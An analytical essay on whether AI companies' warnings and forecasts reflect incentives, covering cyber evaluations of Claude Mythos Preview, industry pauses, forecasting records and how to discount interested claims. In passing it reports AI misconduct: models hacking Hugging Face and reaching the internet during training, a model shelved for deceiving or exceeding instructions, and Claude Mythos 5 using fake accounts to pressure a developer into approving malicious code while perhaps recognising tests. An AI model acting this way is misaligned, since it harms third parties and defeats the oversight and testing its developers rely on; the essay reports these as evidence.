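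Critics also objected to the most widely quoted test result. In a simulated web browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model. But the simulation lacked some of the real browser's defences, and nearly all the successes depended on two flaws that the browser's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Anyone who heard only the 72% figure would have greatly overestimated the danger to an up-to-date browser.

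Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company published the lower figure itself and could have left that test out. They also point out that few firms try to win business customers by saying their product is dangerous.

The best evidence on the model's abilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not raise money from investors. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network.

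These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Anthropic was therefore right that the model was a large advance, although the tests do not establish how much damage a public release would have done.

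Anthropic soon began selling a similar model. Fortune (2026) reported that it released Claude Fable 5, which belongs to the same class as Mythos, on 9 June. That was nine weeks after the Mythos announcement and just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its IPO. Vetted partners received a separate model, Claude Mythos 5.

Any estimate of what those nine weeks cost Anthropic is rough. The growth rates in its prospectus imply revenue of about $11.6 billion between April and June, or $0.9 billion a week. If a better model raises sales by 5%, nine weeks without one cost about $400 million. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic did not have enough computers to serve more customers. Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million of free use.

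In May, investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. A loss of $500 million is about 0.05% of that, so the decision paid for itself if the publicity raised the company's value by the same percentage. Anthropic could not be sure that it would, since frightening news can also put buyers off. But a company that saw no danger could well have made the same choice, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, and a company worth $1 trillion would have to give up much more to provide strong evidence.

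### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026 because of serious problems. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training. OpenAI noticed only after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, which had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

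Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable.

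The estimates below again assume that a better model raises sales by 5%. They use annual revenue of about $50 billion for OpenAI and quarterly revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic.

| Act | Length | Rough cost | Why a company without grave fears might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses in training | Two weeks, then about eleven days | No published figure, but its existing products stayed on sale | It had security failures to fix |
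| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out | $200 million | A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions is a worse product |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Up to $400 million, if the next model comes out six weeks late | Goodwill from lawmakers, recruits and the public |

OpenAI's pauses are poor advertising, since they drew attention to its mistakes. They show that the company took those faults seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its leaders expect a catastrophe, because any careful software company would stop to repair a breach.

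Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", so he meant them as a signal. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The announcement therefore cannot have raised the price of Anthropic's initial public offering. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

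Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause, and shareholders could also sue over a false statement. The delay was therefore probably real, but it may have cost much less than $400 million.

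The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

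Whether the delay was a costly signal depends on how much Anthropic lost, and the estimate of two to three days measures only the benefit to everyone else. A company in a close race can lose a lot of money through a delay that hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also gave better security and alignment as its main reasons, and six weeks may be enough to improve both. Still, if its leaders mainly wanted to postpone dangerous capabilities, the delay was an inefficient way to do it.

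### Sincere warnings can be wrong

Even if Anthropic gave up a great deal to back its warnings, that would show only that its leaders believe them. In 1982, Michael Dertouzos of MIT sincerely feared Japan's computer project, which turned out to be much less of a threat than he thought. Fear can also be flattering, because someone who thinks their work could end the world must also think it is among the most important work anyone is doing, and it is easy to talk oneself into believing that.

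Judging whether a warning is true requires evidence about the technology. The AI Security Institute could check what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview because the model already existed and the institute could test it on a simulated network. Altman and Brockman's warning of November 2026 was about AI "vastly beyond our understanding", which nobody has built yet, so it can't be tested in the same way.

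## Whether people with a stake in AI forecast worse than others

Nobody can yet score predictions about AI beyond human understanding, but many predictions about more ordinary progress can now be checked, and they offer a test of the incentive explanation. If money and attention drive what people claim about AI, people with a stake in it should overestimate it, and their errors should be larger than those of people with nothing to gain.

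Older predictions can't settle whether people with a stake in AI forecast worse than others. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that people have tended to expect AGI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Their sample was weak because, like Muehlhauser's, it consisted of predictions that somebody had chosen to publish. It also reveals little about accuracy, since a prediction for a date 20 years away can't be checked until then. Surveys reach people who would never publish a forecast, but their answers may show the same tendency. AI researchers gave a median date of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in 2023, which was then 24 years away.

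### Todd's ranking

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what four groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders mostly expected slightly too much. Someone who heard a leader say "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

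Todd also scored himself. He had been more hopeful than most forecasters, and he still underestimated AI on several questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
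| Longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
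| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

The revenue result holds even after the later correction to OpenAI's figures. Todd puts Anthropic alone at around $65 billion in September, so the two companies together were well above $90 billion.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer implied a wait of about 29 years, but it took 21 months. By comparison, Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders implies that developments took up to three times as long as the leaders said they would.

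In Todd's ranking, the leaders leaned towards optimism, as the incentive explanation predicts. But contrary to its second prediction, they missed by less than people who had no company to promote.

### Forecasters outside the companies

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most respondents had heard of the survey on social media or through a newsletter. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

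These forecasters predicted scores well on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a test of software repairs and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, although Epoch AI thinks they would have guessed too low even with the right one. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

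Many of the 421 forecasters had a stake in AI, through their careers or their strong fears about it. Yet their largest error about AI itself was an underestimate. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, made bold predictions in a 2021 essay about the following five years. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted AI assistants that could browse the internet and work for long periods. He also predicted American limits on chip sales to China, though he expected them two years later than they came. He was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and about how fast companies could build chip factories. He said hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots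 by 2026, and by his count billions do. Kokotajlo was judging his own work and now has a reputation as a forecaster to protect, but the essay is public and he admitted the misses.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate and other fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

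| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
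| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had earned their title mainly on questions about politics and world affairs, where it is usually right to assume that things will change slowly. The specialists had some stake in AI, since their standing rises with the importance of their subject, but they gave the correct outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

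### Industry staff and outsiders on the same questions

A fair test would put the same questions to people with and without a stake in AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test. Each month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts, including technical staff at leading AI companies, highly cited computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

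Forecasts from people in the industry differed little from those of the other experts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This counts against the idea that working in AI makes people believe exaggerated things about it. It is weaker evidence about what companies tell the public, because survey answers don't raise a company's share price, and someone could give the panel a sober estimate and an investor a more exciting one. The industry group also includes people with very different amounts to gain, and the leaders with the most at stake may not have time for a monthly questionnaire.

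The public, who had the least to gain, expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. The median member of the public predicted a FrontierMath score of 50% by 2030, and the median expert predicted 75%. AI had passed both figures by September 2026. Murphy and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

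The panel kept underestimating AI as late as December 2025. In a survey that month, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was less of a leap than it sounds, because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. (Todd's higher figure of 53% may come from a different set, since the benchmark's problems change.)

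By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the public did. Superforecasters who had answered an earlier survey had since raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had. Todd's ranking may therefore fit superforecasters' earlier forecasts better than their current ones.

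Respondents to the same survey also estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts who assumed that this would happen before 2100 gave a median date of 2050, which is 24 years away. The date researchers gave in 2023 was also 24 years away at the time. Superforecasters said 2047. The two surveys defined the goal differently, but the old tendency to expect AGI in 15 to 25 years seems to persist among people with no company to sell.

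### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder claims than the panel, just as the famous forecasters of the 1960s were bolder than most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey. Whether a forecast failed can depend on its exact wording, such as a "might" or an undefined term.

| Speaker | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | It was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Missed |
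| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure" | Not met by early December 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for code in general |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year | Broadly right, perhaps some months early |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Right about 2026, and too cautious |
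| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI "might" be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of software engineers' work | Open until January 2027 |

Musk's wording leaves little room for a generous interpretation. AI was already far better than people at some tasks by the end of 2025, but surpassing a person's intelligence has to mean more than that, since pocket calculators also outperform people at some tasks. His second forecast is stricter because it covers anything a human can do and includes the words "for sure". In October 2026, people were still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind, so Musk would be right only if AI improved extraordinarily fast by the end of December.

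Amodei did not limit his forecast about code to his own company. About six months later, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, he defended it as "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a narrower claim that outsiders could not easily check. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, marks the original forecast as false in the sense that matters, because the number of lines a machine writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. One member of the expert panel called the forecast "a fantastic dud". Still, AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code by October 2026, so Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but too early, much as Todd's rule would suggest.

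Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI, did better than the scientists. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called one of Schmidt's 2025 forecasts about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem about the flow of fluids, and hundreds of other results from OpenAI followed in October. Marcus had far less money at stake than Schmidt. He has also been right, for example when he predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of that year.

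OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" fits poorly with the incentive explanation. The company stood to gain from predicting a major result in mathematics, but it predicted less than it achieved within about a year. It may have wanted to seem responsible, or it may have been as surprised as everyone else.

The leaders also disagree. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That August Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years". One possible reason is that Google pays for DeepMind, while Anthropic had to keep raising money from investors. But Hassabis also sets a high standard for AGI, and there are too few leaders to separate the two explanations.

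AI leaders look worse in lists of famous predictions than in Todd's analysis. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts, and the four failures include claims by Musk, Amodei and Altman. But the site sets out to record "the loudest public predictions", which creates a selection effect. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates and warns of a similar selection effect in its sample. Both lists are likely to miss modest predictions that came true, such as a leader correctly forecasting a 10% improvement.

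### Optimists in a period of fast progress

Todd's comparison also has weaknesses. Panel members had to give numerical answers to questions that somebody else had written, while company leaders chose what to predict and how vaguely to word it. Murphy and colleagues say they cannot directly compare the leaders' claims with the panel's answers. Leaders also know about unreleased models, so their good forecasts may reflect inside information.

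The panel question closest to the leaders' claims was about three scenarios for 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who answered 23% might have been certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute corrected the wording and said that its main findings stood, but the 23% is a poor measure of how likely the experts thought the leaders were to be right.

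Todd was not a neutral judge either. In March 2025 he had argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He must have welcomed a finding that the hype had been nearly right. But he published his own misses, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

A more serious problem is that 18 months of fast progress will make any optimist look skilful. The rows in Todd's table are not independent tests, because most of them depended on whether models would improve faster than before. The 2022 tournament also covered climate technology, which progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Climate specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide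 from the air as they actually did, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, the two groups did about equally well.

AI forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. An analysis for Open Philanthropy examined an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

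The leaders' most important claims are about jobs, AGI and catastrophe, and success at forecasting benchmark results is weak evidence of accuracy on those subjects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August 2025, Musk agreed with a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Neither deadline has passed. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

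A stake in AI can therefore predict which way someone will be wrong without predicting how wrong they will be. Statisticians split a forecaster's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

A biased forecaster can be more accurate than an unbiased one, because accuracy depends on both bias and spread. Bias is how far the forecasts are from the truth on average, and spread is how much they vary around their own average. Suppose a company insider's predicted dates are six months too early on average, with a spread of four months. The average squared error is 6² + 4² = 52, so the typical miss is about seven months. An outsider who is right on average but has a spread of 12 months typically misses by a year. The insider's greater accuracy might come from having seen the next model.

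Outsiders were also biased in the recent AI forecasts, tending to expect too little progress. Todd traces his own low forecasts to two mistakes unrelated to money. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow part of the way back to the earlier trend. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

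The ranking could also reverse without anyone changing a forecast. Several of the leaders' boldest deadlines fall between now and early 2029. If progress slowed next year, their errors would grow with each deadline they missed, and the panel's cautious dates would start to look more accurate.

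## How much to discount interested and disinterested claims

Most people who make claims about AI have no forecasting record that anyone can check, so listeners often judge them by what they stand to gain or lose. The discount is how much less weight a listener gives a statement because of who makes it. Listeners can use probability theory to work out how large it should be.

### A worked example

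Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has built a model that can carry out a certain kind of research unaided. The listener asks the company's leader, who would say yes 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, because a yes pleases investors either way.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the leader's yes it is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. A listener can combine it with the starting belief by using odds:

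new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.19 gives about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other speakers.

| Speaker | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Independent tester | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
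| Tester who leans on company data | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| Committed sceptic | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |

The leader's yes raises the listener's belief by only three percentage points because the leader has an incentive to say yes and would probably have done so even if the claim were false. But that incentive isn't evidence that the claim is false, so the listener's belief shouldn't fall below the 20% it started at.

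People are most informative when they say something against their own interests. A "no" from the leader or a "yes" from the sceptic changes belief as much as the same answer from the independent tester.

These percentages are invented, and a real listener has to estimate them. They depend on the claim as well as the speaker. If customers could try the model next week and expose a false claim, the same leader might say yes only 30% of the time when the answer was no. A yes would then raise the listener's belief from 20% to 44%. So no single discount suits everything a company says, from a test result that outsiders can repeat to a prediction about the 2030s.

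### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The writer C. S. Lewis described a common version in 1941 and named it Bulverism, after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains the mistake by the opponent's motives. People who explain AI hype by incentives make this error when they offer a motive in place of evidence that a claim was false.

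It is reasonable to consider a speaker's interests when the speaker's word is the only evidence. Readers of a machine-checked proof need not care who paid for it, as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem. But if a company announces that an unreleased model is far better than the last one, readers have to decide how much to trust the company.

Many claims about AI fall between these cases. A company may run ten tests and accurately report only the most flattering score. The score needs little discount, but the suggestion that it is typical needs a large one.

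### What silence reveals

A biased speaker can convey little through cheap talk, meaning claims that listeners cannot check. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a biased speaker with proof can convey a great deal. In a simple version of his model, a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100. The seller can prove it at no cost or stay silent, but cannot forge the proof.

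Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 50 out of 100. Every seller with a better product then gains by proving its quality. The sellers who stay silent now have products below 50, with an average of 25, so those above 25 also gain by disclosing theirs. This continues until only the seller with the worst possible product has nothing to gain from disclosure. Buyers therefore learn the truth, even though every seller would have liked to exaggerate.

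AI companies can have respectable reasons for withholding results, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous methods from criminals. Listeners therefore can't assume the worst about every withheld result, as they could if companies fitted this model exactly. Suppose a quarter of sellers must stay silent whatever the quality of their products. The others will then stay silent only if their quality is below about 33, and buyers can't tell the two groups apart. Half of all silent sellers are those who had no choice, whose products average 50, and the other half have products that average about 17, so buyers should expect a quality of about 33 from a silent seller.

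A company can also disclose things that make it look bad. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the limitations of its monitoring. Anthropic also reported that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for volunteering alarming facts, but it deserves that credit only if it left out nothing worse. An outsider who has seen the private evidence can help settle whether it did.

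### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could sensibly choose between two specialists who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the specialists' arguments, how many others agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their past success.

A novice usually can't judge a technical argument directly. But when two specialists disagree, and one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to trust the first more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can give them too. The same applies to executives who are interviewed often.

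Agreement is easy to overrate. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. More generally, if a first expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only when

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert had some chance of catching the first one's mistakes. Suppose ten company leaders all say yes in the earlier example. If they formed their opinions independently, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.19 to the tenth power, or about 5.6, and belief would rise from 20% to 58%. If nine of them were repeating the first, belief would rise only to 23%, the same as with one leader. Ten news stories based on one company's press release should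 likewise count as one claim.

Credentials come from other experts, so they have the same weakness if the whole profession shares a mistake. Goldman thought shared biases were more troubling than one person's financial interest because they are harder for outsiders to see. He suggested that researchers who compete for funds might habitually exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings. Winston and Moravec described something like this in the AI laboratories of the 1970s.

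Goldman thought that past success might be the best evidence. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. We can now check the forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 and 2026, but not yet the forecasts of AGI in the 2030s.

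*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) rejects much of this programme. It accepts Goldman's view that novices can't settle technical questions themselves, but doubts that they can reliably pick the better expert. This criticism has some force for AI, where Goldman's tests often conflict. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and strongly disagree about whether AI endangers humanity. A novice therefore can't use their credentials to decide whom to believe. But novices can try released AI products on work they understand, an advantage they lack with astronomy or medicine.

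### How much money changes medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of how financial interests affect published claims, because most clinical trial reports name the sponsor. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, has used these reports to compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an early version of the Cochrane review, which drew on 48 papers. In that review, company-sponsored studies were more likely than others to find that a treatment worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that company-sponsored studies had positive outcomes 1.32 times as often as other studies, with a margin of error from 1.21 to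 1.44. At that rate, if 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, about 66 of 100 company-sponsored studies would too. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* adds that the Cochrane review's 2017 update, which drew on 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, reached much the same results.

The company studies did not score worse on the usual measures of quality, such as the risk of bias in how researchers ran the trials. One possible explanation for the difference is that the researchers drew conclusions that the data did not justify. If so, a reader who looked at the results and skipped the conclusions could have avoided some of the bias. Companies may also choose to test treatments that they have good reason to expect will work, and any part of the difference that comes from this choice would need no discount.

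A rough calculation shows how much a gap of this size could matter. Suppose half of all treatments work, and independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. Suppose company studies favour 66% overall, and all the extra favourable results come from treatments that don't work. Company studies would then favour 52% of the treatments that don't work. A favourable independent study would raise belief in a treatment from 50% to 80%, while a favourable company study would raise it to 61%. On these assumptions, it is reasonable to discount the company study heavily, but not to ignore it.

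The gap varies between fields. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports and 5% of company-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions. In surgery, five of 11 studies found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results, and six found none.

Figures from medicine don't apply directly to AI, because drug trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to compare fairly, while AI developers choose their own tests and often change them. An AI company's leaders may also exaggerate more in an interview than medical researchers would in a journal. Still, the medical evidence shows that money can change what professionals conclude even when their methods look sound.

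### People with less to gain

Many people who speak about AI own no shares in AI companies and earn no salary from them. They still have other interests, and the companies' claims can reach them indirectly.

| Speaker | What they may still gain | How company hype could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | A larger budget if AI seems dangerous, and credit if their country attracts AI investment | They need the companies' permission to test unreleased models |
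| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Donations, influence and continued access | Private company data, and friends who work at the companies |
| Academics who answer surveys | Grants, and vindication for their own methods | Published test scores, company research grants and former students |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Attention for their warnings, and recognition for their life's work | Former colleagues and students at the companies |
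| Former company staff | Reputation, donations to new organisations, and sometimes the value of shares they kept | Beliefs and friendships they formed while working there |
| Sceptics | Sales of books and newsletters, speaking fees and an audience | They may spend so much time on the boldest claims that they overlook quieter progress |

Government testers can disagree with the companies whose models they test. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found the model the most aggressive they had tested. The two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The institute also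 ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so its agreement with Anthropic that the model was a large advance is stronger evidence than an endorsement of the company's figures would be.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that seeks donations to develop safer AI. Neither man needs to please an AI company, but both helped invent the methods behind today's systems, and they may find it easier than others to believe that those methods are immensely powerful. Because they share this background and have known each other for decades, their agreement should count as more than one opinion but less than two. LeCun, who dismisses most such fears, worked for Meta for years and has since started an AI company, so he has a larger financial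 stake than either of them.

Some former employees have taken financial risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose them is evidence of his sincerity. OpenAI later dropped the threat to former employees' shares. However, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project depends on people taking its forecasts seriously, and he formed many of his views among people who expected AGI soon. People in such circles can spread hype without being paid to, sometimes as the "criti-hype" that Vinsel described.

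Sceptics have less money at stake than executives, but a book contract can matter more to a writer than a rise in the share price does to a billionaire. Readers of Gary Marcus's newsletter subscribe partly to hear what is wrong with AI, and he would probably lose some of them if he changed his mind. A concession from a sceptic should therefore count for more than another criticism. *AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls generative AI useful, which readers would hardly have expected from a book with that title, and this is better evidence than the same remark from OpenAI.

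### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has examined Anthropic more closely than almost any other outside group has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

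Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre it shared with some of those employees. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

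Bass (2026) makes a harsher accusation in a social-media post, alleging that METR depends on funders whose wealth comes largely from Anthropic shares. Bass is a hostile critic, and nobody should treat the claim as established without checking METR's accounts. Even if it is true, it doesn't show which way METR would lean. Funders with Anthropic shares might welcome a reassuring report, but Bass also says that METR and its allies profit from fear of AI, which would favour an alarming one.

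METR has a more ordinary interest in attention because, like a company, a nonprofit has to persuade its funders that its subject matters. Its best-known graph plots the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were closer to real work. It argues that METR could reasonably have made this its main result, and that the study would then have had much less impact. In June, METR (2026) sent its supporters a progress report that listed tasks AI could now complete, including some that would take people weeks.

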